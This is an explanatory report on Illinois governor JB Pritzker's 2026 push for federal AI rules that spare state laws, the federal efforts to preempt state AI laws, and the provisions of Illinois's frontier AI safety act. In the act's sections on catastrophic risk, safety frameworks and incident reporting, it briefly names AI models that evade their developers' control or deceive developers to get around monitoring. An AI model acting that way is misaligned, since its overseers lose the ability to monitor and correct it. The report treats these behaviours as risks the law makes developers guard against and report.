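# JB Pritzker's November 2026 call for federal AI regulation

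## The governor, the new Congress and the question of state AI laws

On 4 November 2026, the day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois published about 200 proposals for the Congress that takes office in January. In the list, titled "Fighting for Illinois: The Day One Agenda", he asks for a federal framework on digital privacy, artificial intelligence (AI) safety and data centers. According to WTTW News' *With New Democratic Congress Incoming, Pritzker Calls for Federal AI Regulations* (2026), he wants federal action to build on what Illinois and other states have already done, without overriding it. Four months earlier, he had signed a law that made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to regulate the companies behind the most advanced AI models.

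The dispute is over the condition. Industry groups also want a national AI law, but largely to prevent a different law in each state, and a law written for that purpose could override the Illinois act.

### Why a governor lobbies Congress

Pritzker, a Democrat, won his third term on 3 November against the Republican Darren Bailey, whom he had beaten once before. Kaufmann (2026), in *JB Pritzker wins historic third term as Illinois governor*, notes that no Democrat had won the office three times before, and that the last governor to do so was Jim Thompson, a Republican, in 1982. Pritzker's party has also controlled both chambers of the state legislature, so his state proposals start with majority support.

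Pritzker has no vote in Congress, and his claim to its attention rests on the work that state agencies do for the federal government. They run programs such as Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, under federal rules and with a great deal of federal money, so federal cuts soon cause problems for the state. According to the governor's press release, *Gov. Pritzker Releases “Fighting for Illinois”* (State of Illinois Newsroom, 2026), Pritzker told his deputy governors and agencies to identify the federal decisions and funding cuts that did the most harm in Illinois, and to say what Congress should do about them. His office had kept a record of such changes for two years, expecting that Democrats would one day be able to reverse them (Szalinski, 2026, *On 1st day since winning 3rd term as governor*). He now expects the state's two senators to carry the agenda. They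 are Tammy Duckworth and Juliana Stratton, his lieutenant governor, who won her Senate seat on the night he was re-elected.

AI does not fit this account very well. The press release mentions "AI guardrails" apart from the agencies' findings, in a sentence of older calls that Pritzker "renews", alongside ending the war in Iran and raising the federal minimum wage. Illinois has its own AI statute to protect, which Congress has the power to override, and is not asking Washington to fix an AI program that state agencies run.

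Pritzker is weighing a run for president in 2028. *Pritzker unveils ‘Day One’ agenda for Congress* (Miller, 2026) repeats an NBC News report that he spent millions of dollars on battleground races in the midterms, including $1 million for the Democrat who challenged Governor Greg Abbott of Texas. NBC News also got the agenda first. When a reporter asked whether the document was really a program for the next Democratic president, Pritzker replied that it concerned the next six months. He would not say when he will decide about running. Duckworth volunteered that she would support him if he ran.

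Both readings of the agenda are probably right. A 75-page national program, released the morning after an election, is useful to Pritzker, who may soon run for national office. But it also includes items far too local for a campaign platform, such as federal help to reopen a beef plant in Joslin, Illinois, and a governor with no plans for higher office would have the same reason to defend a law he signed in July.

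### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

The midterms gave Pritzker a friendlier audience in Congress. By 22 November, Democrats had won 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to the Associated Press count in ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They also had 258 of the 435 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, with four races undecided. By 2 December they had won one of those four races, which brought their House total to 259, according to Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026).

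The House figure is not yet final because three races are undecided. In Minnesota's 1st district, the Democrat led the Republican incumbent by 324 votes when a recount began, and the state expects to certify the result on 8 December. Two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on 12 December. Democrats will have between 259 and 262 seats, more than the 218 needed for a majority, and Republicans will have between 173 and 176.

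The new Congress, the 120th, convenes on 3 January 2027, when members take their oaths (Mascaro, 2026, *Dreams, desks and selfies*). The Twentieth Amendment sets that date but lets Congress choose another by law, so it could change, according to Congress Countdown, a site that tracks the legislative calendar. Until the new Congress convenes, the outgoing one, with Republican majorities in both chambers, keeps its full power to pass laws, including laws about AI.

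The new Democratic majority in the House has its own 100-day agenda. ABC News reports plans for early votes to reverse the Republicans' Medicaid cuts and restore expired health insurance tax credits, along with a series of investigations into the administration. The first two closely match requests in Pritzker's document. None of the three is an AI bill, so the governor's AI proposals will have to compete for time with measures the party campaigned on.

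Donald Trump remains president until January 2029. He can veto what Congress passes, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override him. WTTW News describes his approach to AI as laissez-faire and says it is uncertain whether he would have any interest in signing the kind of bill Pritzker wants. Pritzker was more hopeful at his press conference. He said Trump "might be willing to talk to Democrats" after such a defeat and that the agenda included things the president may agree with, though he named none of them in the answer that Miller transcribed. Duckworth's plan was to put bills in front of Trump and dare him to veto them. That may work for health insurance, where a veto would obviously hurt voters, but a rule about safety testing at a few AI companies seems less likely to put the same pressure on him.

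### Which models and which companies

The state laws at the center of the dispute cover only frontier models, the most capable AI models, and identify them by the amount of computation used to train them.

During training, computers repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. Training computation is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. Legislators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. It is a rough guide to ability, because better methods produce a more capable model with the same amount of arithmetic.

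The bill text that the Illinois General Assembly published sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary of the act as signed, gives the same figure. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total. A hundred thousand such chips, running together without any loss, would need about twelve days. The threshold therefore excludes nearly everyone except companies with very large data centers.

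The count includes later work on a model as well as the first training run. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to refine it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the refined model is a frontier model. Without this rule, a developer could stay outside the law by splitting the work into stages.

A fixed computing threshold also covers more models every year, as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful exceed it now, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, an analysis by another law firm, Crowell & Moring. The analysis cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

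For this reason the laws add a second test, based on size. A large frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) specifies that this is the developer's revenue in the preceding year, so the test does not depend on how much any single model earns. A start-up that trained one enormous model on borrowed money would have some duties as a frontier developer, but the heaviest duties would apply only once its annual revenue exceeded $500 million. In Illinois, the heaviest duties include a yearly audit by an outside body, which neither California nor New York requires.

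Illinois's law also applies to companies based elsewhere, such as in San Francisco. Crowell & Moring's lawyers point out that each of the three state laws covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in its state, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. A company that wants to escape Illinois's rules therefore has much more to gain from a federal law that removes them than from moving.

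### What a federal law could do to a state law

Article VI of the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. When Congress legislates on a subject within its powers, it can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. A statute can state that it displaces state law, or it can include a clause that preserves it. If it does neither, the courts decide whether a state law conflicts with the federal one or intrudes on a field that Congress meant to reserve for federal law. A federal AI bill that didn't mention state laws could therefore still displace them, so Pritzker would want the bill to preserve them explicitly.

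In a hypothetical case, a state requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year. If Congress then passes a law requiring the same companies only to publish a safety plan, does the state's audit requirement still apply?

Under floor preemption, the state's audit requirement survives because the federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed. The company must therefore publish the plan Congress requires and also pay for the state's audit. The neighboring state, which had no AI law, now benefits from the plan. A state law weaker than the federal one would lose its practical effect, since companies would have to meet the higher standard anyway.

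Under ceiling preemption, the federal standard is also the maximum, so the state cannot require the audit. The company publishes its plan and dismisses the auditor. The audit requirement remains in state law, but the attorney general can no longer enforce it, and the legislature cannot replace it with another duty that goes beyond the plan.

A moratorium that stops states from enforcing their AI laws would suspend the audit requirement, while one that only stops them from passing new laws would leave it in force. Suppose Congress suspends enforcement for five years. If it also passes the safety-plan law, the company must provide the plan but doesn't need an audit during that time. If it passes the moratorium alone, the company needs neither. The audit requirement returns after five years unless Congress extends the moratorium.

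Pritzker's condition amounts to a demand for a floor. The strictness of a federal standard and its effect on the states are separate choices. Congress could require yearly audits itself and make that the ceiling. Our hypothetical state would lose nothing on the day the law took effect, but it would be unable to respond later if audits missed something important and Congress was slow to act. Scope is a third choice. A ceiling that covers only the safety of frontier models would end the state's audit but leave its rules on, say, chatbots for children in place.

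The main argument against a floor is that state laws would still differ. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told Capitol News Illinois, in a story carried by WTTW News, that the big concern is conflicting state laws, which become costly for companies. Her examples extended beyond frontier models to chatbots and AI used in education and therapy. The concern has some merit for these other products, because states can regulate the same product in many different ways. It is weaker for frontier models, because the Illinois act largely tracks the California and New York laws, according to lawyers at Latham & Watkins. A company that meets the strictest of the three laws has already met most of the requirements of the other two.

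Some supporters of state regulation also dislike the patchwork. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, said in the same story that a robust federal law on catastrophic AI risks would be preferable to 50 different state laws, and that states had acted only because Washington had not. His position leaves room for states to give up their own rules in return for a strong national one. Pritzker's leaves less room for that trade, but his condition, as WTTW News paraphrases it, protects what states "have already done". A federal law that spared the three existing frontier acts and barred the other 47 states from passing their own would arguably meet that condition, but it would not be a floor on which all states could build.

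## Federal attempts to block state AI laws, May 2025 to June 2026

Pritzker's demand that a federal law leave state laws standing followed several federal attempts to limit them. Between May 2025 and June 2026, members of Congress and the Trump administration tried five times to stop states from regulating AI or to narrow what they could regulate. None of these attempts has voided a state law. Some states held back under the pressure, but Illinois did not.

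### The Illinois laws at stake

By the end of 2025, Illinois had at least half a dozen AI laws, none of them about frontier models. Capitol News Illinois reviewed them in *Illinois leaders ‘won’t back down’ following Trump’s order limiting AI regulation*, a story carried by IPM Newsroom.

Pritzker signed House Bill 1806 in August 2025. It bars licensed mental health professionals from using AI in therapy or counseling, but they may still use it for administrative and support work. Bob Morgan, the Democratic state representative who introduced the bill, had learned that patients of online counseling services were talking to chatbots without knowing it.

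House Bill 3773 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion in a way that discriminates by race, religion, sex or age, even unintentionally. Employers must also disclose that they use AI for these purposes.

The other laws are narrower. House Bill 1859 bars community colleges from using AI instead of human teachers as primary instructors. House Bills 4762 and 4875 let performers and artists take legal action over unauthorized digital copies of their work or likeness. House Bill 4623, which Attorney General Kwame Raoul initiated, clarifies that the state's child pornography laws cover AI-generated images.

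### The 10-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to the party's budget package, the "Big Beautiful Bill". The moratorium would have barred states for 10 years from enforcing any law or regulation on AI models, AI systems or automated decision-making systems. Laws that removed legal obstacles to AI or made it easier to deploy were exempt.

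Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the measure in committee. He argued that nobody believed AI should go unregulated, but that Congress should regulate it, not the states. Morgan's reply appears in Miller (2025), *Rep. Morgan calls congressional AI proposal ‘as dumb as it is risky’*. Morgan wrote that federal preemption was hardly new, but that he could not think of another case in which the federal government had blocked state rules before setting any standard of its own. He was right about the text, which suspended state rules without offering a federal rule in return.

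The moratorium would have suspended Illinois's hiring law before it took effect and made the therapy law, still a bill that May, unenforceable from the start. It might also have blocked the state's child pornography law. The House version exempted criminal laws, but the version Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in the Senate did not, as Alvarez (2025) points out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Alvarez gives a similar Utah law as an example of what the Senate text could have blocked.

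Because the moratorium was in a budget bill, the Senate could pass it by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster. But everything in a reconciliation bill must concern the budget, and a ban on state AI laws does not obviously do that. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on these rules, raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to federal broadband grants.

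People disagreed about how much broadband money a state could lose under the revisions. Alvarez thinks one revision probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband program at risk, although the bill added only $500 million to it. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, writes that the final drafts were narrower and put a state's broadband money at risk only if the state accepted a share of the new $500 million.

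Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed on a five-year version. Blackburn soon turned against it. She said it could let large technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives, and that Congress should pass its own online safety and privacy laws before blocking state laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.

That margin overstates the opposition. Alvarez, who was glad to see the moratorium fail, attributes the result to vague drafting and the awkward workarounds that reconciliation required, and does not conclude that 99 senators wanted to protect state AI laws. Republican leaders were trying again within five months, which supports this reading. But outside reconciliation they would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support.

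### The defense bill

The next attempt involved the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 17 November 2025, reports emerged that House Republican leaders were considering adding a provision to preempt state AI laws. Trump backed the idea the next day on his social network, Truth Social, claiming that state overregulation threatened a boom in AI investment.

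Raoul joined 35 other attorneys general, from both Democratic states and Republican ones such as Idaho, Mississippi and South Carolina, in a letter against the proposed ban on state AI laws. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025) sets out their argument. They argued that state attorneys general deal directly with harm from AI, including scams that imitate a grandchild's voice and chatbots that encourage self-harm, and often rely on state law to do so. A ban would remove those laws without replacing them. The coalition asked Congress to work with the states on federal protections instead, and Pritzker made a similar request a year later.

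Congress passed the defense bill without the ban. By then Trump had turned to an instrument that needed no votes.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. In its opening section, the administration argues that 50 states produce 50 sets of rules, which start-ups find hardest to follow. It also argues that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that, in Trump's view, may force models to produce false results. It objects that other laws reach beyond the borders of the states that passed them, and says the United States can win its race with "adversaries" only if its companies are free of cumbersome rules. Trump had Chinese competitors in mind, according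 to an Associated Press report in ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025).

The point about start-ups has some merit, and even Alvarez allows that small firms' worries about cost may not be baseless. But Alvarez argues that the largest companies can afford to comply and would gain at least as much from preemption as small firms would. Many of the largest companies also opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a single national standard. The figure of 50 regimes was exaggerated. Every state introduced AI bills in 2025, but only 38 adopted any, about 100 measures in all.

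The argument about China is harder to test, because the order contains no estimate of how much state laws slow American developers. The Illinois laws of the time seem unlikely to have done so, because they restrict what therapists, employers and colleges do with AI, and a company could train a new model without having to comply with any of them.

At the signing of the executive order, Trump said developers should have "a central source of approval" and not have to go to California, New York or Illinois, whose governor he called "a totally unreasonable person" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*). The complaint did not fit Illinois, where none of the AI laws then on the books required a developer to get the state's approval for a model.

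### Why an order cannot void a state law

An executive order cannot preempt state laws, because preemption rests on laws that Congress passes. It is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him, and it does not bind the states. According to Bullock, the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, made the same point on X before Trump signed it.

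The president can still tell those officials to use powers they already have. They can sue states, attach conditions to federal money, or write federal rules where Congress has authorized an agency to. Trump's order calls for all of these, and each has its own legal weakness.

**Lawsuits.** Trump's order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing, among other grounds, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that this limits what states may do even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause.

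Bullock doubts that this would work against the laws the administration most dislikes. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that affected farmers in other states. It held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors in-state businesses over outsiders. Critics of state AI laws prefer a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, under which a court can strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used that test against New York's frontier law, arguing that the law's safety benefits were unlikely to be substantial. Bullock replies that weighing those benefits is the legislature's job, and thinks courts would probably agree. If so, the Illinois act, which resembles New York's, should also be fairly safe from such a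 challenge.

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. At a minimum, it had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second group could include frontier laws, which require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A leaked draft of the order had criticized California's frontier law by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. Trump signed a version without either passage, but Bullock still expected the administration to target the California and New York laws.

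In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which provides $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. States had planned to spend about $21 billion of that on things other than building networks. Under the order, states on the Commerce list would lose access to this "non-deployment" money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Agencies also had to consider similar conditions on their other discretionary grants. A state that had already passed an AI law could keep such a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

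Bullock concludes that it is unclear whether the government could legally withhold the broadband money. Congress set a formula for dividing it and did not expressly let the agency in charge hold back a state's share over an unrelated policy. The order tries to link the two by claiming that differing AI laws threaten the building of broadband networks, which Bullock finds hard to take seriously. A federal court in Rhode Island also recently ruled it unlawful for the Department of Transportation to require states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. But the broadband statute protects the agency unusually well, since courts can overturn its funding decisions under that law only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock adds that years of delay could deter some states whatever the courts eventually decided.

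In the order, Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates telecommunications, and Bullock reports that specialists agree almost unanimously that it has no authority over AI. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require models to change truthful answers.

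### What the administration has done with the order

Litigation is the only one of the three main methods that the administration has clearly used against a state. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, within the 30 days allowed, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). On 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law that Trump had singled out, and the department moved to join the suit on 24 April. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law.

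The Justice Department (2026) based its argument on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, not on interstate commerce. It alleged that Colorado required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. That theory matters to Illinois because its hiring law also holds employers responsible for outcomes.

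No court settled the question. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May, Colorado's legislature replaced the ban on algorithmic discrimination with a weaker law that mostly requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had wanted to get rid of the old law for some time, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the Justice Department.

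The department took a smaller step in Minnesota, which bans websites and apps from letting users "nudify" images of people with AI. After xAI sued over that law too, the department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, which gives the government's views in someone else's case. As Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

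Neither case involves Illinois or a frontier AI law, and it isn't clear that the task force was behind either. Axios asked about Colorado and got no immediate answer. The department created another AI task force in November 2026, but to coordinate enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

The Commerce Department missed its deadline for the list. It still had not published the list in late June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors free enterprise. The delay held up other parts of the order, because the FCC's 90 days begin only when the list appears and the broadband condition cannot apply without a list of states.

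The broadband agency, a branch of the Commerce Department, postponed its own notice in March. At the end of June its head promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early September the agency said that some of the $21 billion would go toward homes and businesses that still lacked service, but that further guidance would not come soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting when Keith (2026) published *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* on 30 September. No state appears to have lost broadband money over an AI law by December 2026. The delay is a poor way to punish states with AI laws because it has hit states without them just as hard.

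The FTC also missed its deadline, publishing a proposed statement on 1 July, nearly four months late. The statement targeted the Colorado provision that the state had already repealed. Noah Kenney, a consultant on AI governance, told States Newsroom that the statement's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption" (*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

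Pressure did work in some Republican-led legislatures. When Utah legislators took up a bill modeled on the California and New York frontier laws, the White House told them in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill stalled. In Florida, the House refused to advance DeSantis's AI proposals, and its speaker cited Trump's view that regulation was a federal matter. Levy (2026) describes both episodes in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. A memo from Trump's White House has much less influence on Democrats in Illinois, who lose no support among their own voters by defying it.

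### How Illinois replied

Pritzker's office called the order "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach", and the threat to rural broadband "reckless". His spokesperson added that Illinois would keep adopting "common-sense" AI policies. The governor's office and Raoul's said they were reviewing the order and considering what to do next.

Legislators criticized the order more bluntly. Morgan wrote that he would not let Trump or technology executives decide whether families were protected from health insurers that use AI to deny care, or from "predatory AI therapists". Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who had sponsored the artists' bills in the state Senate, saw the order as proof of how much influence very rich people had over the president. She did not object to federal AI law in general, and praised the administration for the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against AI-generated sexual images.

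Miller (2025) printed Representative Daniel Didech's full answer in *Illinois legislator vows that state ‘won’t be bullied’ by Trump executive order*. Didech favored federal rules on many aspects of AI, but he complained that Trump was threatening money that federal law guaranteed to the states, to punish those that had acted when Washington had not. He also warned that officials could use the order's phrase "truthful outputs" to press companies into repeating government propaganda.

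Despite the order, the legislature passed a bill on frontier models almost unanimously, with Republican support, and it had reached Pritzker by mid-June 2026. Its sponsor, Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," when asked about Trump's threat.

### The March framework and the June draft

Trump's order had also called for a proposal to Congress, the only way his administration could displace state laws. The order barred the proposal from preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Those exceptions would probably have protected Illinois's child pornography law and perhaps its community college law, but they did not cover its hiring law.

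The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's approach and to legislate on children's safety, intellectual property and free speech. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described the four-page framework as more a list of priorities than a plan. *Chilly reception from Democrats signals challenges for Trump's US AI framework* (Whitford, 2026) reported that Democratic leaders in Congress thought it offered too little regulation to fill the gap that preemption would leave. Passing such a law would take 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats' reaction mattered more than the Republicans'.

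The next attempt was a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. According to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026), it would preempt state limits on AI development for three years. It would also set federal rules, including the transparency and audit provisions described in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026). Thirteen months earlier, Obernolte had supported a 10-year moratorium with no such rules.

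A ban on state limits to AI development would probably have left Illinois's therapy and hiring laws in force, because they govern the use of AI. It was much more likely to block the frontier bill on Pritzker's desk, which regulated developers.

The draft drew wide criticism. On the day it appeared, three House Democrats who lead their party's commission on AI, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said they did not support it and that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026). Levy reported withering criticism from prominent members of both parties. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that groups representing industry, civil society and labor also objected, though it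 still considered the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. The White House was another obstacle because it had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan had released the text to collect reactions before introducing a bill. They introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, after Pritzker had signed the Illinois bill.

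## The Illinois frontier AI law of July 2026

Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or Senate Bill 315, in Chicago on 6 July 2026. The act will require the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents to the state and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow the plans. Illinois can fine a company for misleading the public about a risk or for breaking its own safety rules. Developers will not need the state's approval to release a model, and officials cannot use the act to keep a model off the market because they think it is dangerous.

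### Passage and signing

In April, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI backed SB 3444, a bill on developers' liability for AI catastrophes. Anthropic opposed it and supported SB 3261, which would also have made developers liable for severe harm to children. Both companies then supported Senate Bill 315, which has no section on children and neither creates nor removes any right of victims to sue.

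Senators replaced the bill's entire text by floor amendment and passed it on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert. The House approved it six days later. The Senate voted 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that all five senators who voted against it were Republicans.

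OpenAI had pushed for a federal framework. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told a state Senate committee in April that the federal government had the resources and expertise to lead on frontier safety, but added that Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel".

At the signing, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". He thought they were unwilling because many were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". That explanation only partly fits the industry, since several technology trade groups opposed the bill but two of the leading developers supported it, and Anthropic sent representatives to the ceremony.

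### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

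The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The signed act sets the property threshold at $1 billion, the same as in the California and New York laws. Some press reports, including Dougherty's account of the signing, put it at $1 million. That figure may come from the act's penalty section, where $1 million is the maximum fine for a first violation. A law with a $1 million threshold would cover far more than catastrophes, because one ordinary cyberattack on a mid-sized company can cost more than that.

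Intangible property counts toward the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not. Losses from separate incidents are not added together. If a model ran 500 unrelated frauds that cost $4 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

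Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, argued at the signing that the harms were not theoretical, citing an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI to attack a municipal water and drainage utility. Neither example seems to fit the definition. Help with a weapon counts only for the four kinds listed, which do not include guns. The attack on the utility would count as a cyberattack only if the AI had acted without meaningful human oversight, and it would still have to reach the threshold for injuries or damage. Didech's cases are good evidence that people already do harm with AI, but they provide little evidence about the likelihood of the much larger disasters the definition covers.

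### What developers must publish

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company.

Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company is a large developer. Many developers already publish a "system card" describing a model's abilities and risks, and this is enough if it contains the required information.

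The safety framework, which only large developers need, is a standing document on how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the protections the company applies, and how it reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- the use of outside parties to assess risks and protections;
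- the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- the response to safety incidents;
- the risks of the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The act leaves the content of these policies to the developer. A company can set a high threshold for danger and weak protections and still comply. But breaking its own published framework is a violation, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A company may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

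Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their in-house use of models, normally every three months.

### The yearly audit

From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before this requirement applies. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an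 auditor who wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict notes and copies.

The auditor's main task is to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, in-house risk summaries and truthful statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit covers them only as far as the developer's own framework does. The auditor must describe and explain any material departure from the rules and recommend improvements. In the report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and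 given them real authority.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. The developer makes the redactions itself, so neither the public nor the state automatically sees the full report.

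An audit of this kind can show that a company kept its promises without showing that its models are safe. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill. He told Dougherty that a company could promise four steps and take all four, and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world".

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the agency and the attorney general. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

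A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Deception is the only type of incident that a developer must report before anyone is hurt or any property is lost. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty under this section to tell Illinois until someone was injured.

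The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish or silence them for telling the state, a federal authority or a manager about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director whom the employee accuses does not get that briefing. The state's general Whistleblower Act covers other employees, and the bill amended it to protect anyone who discloses a violation in good faith.

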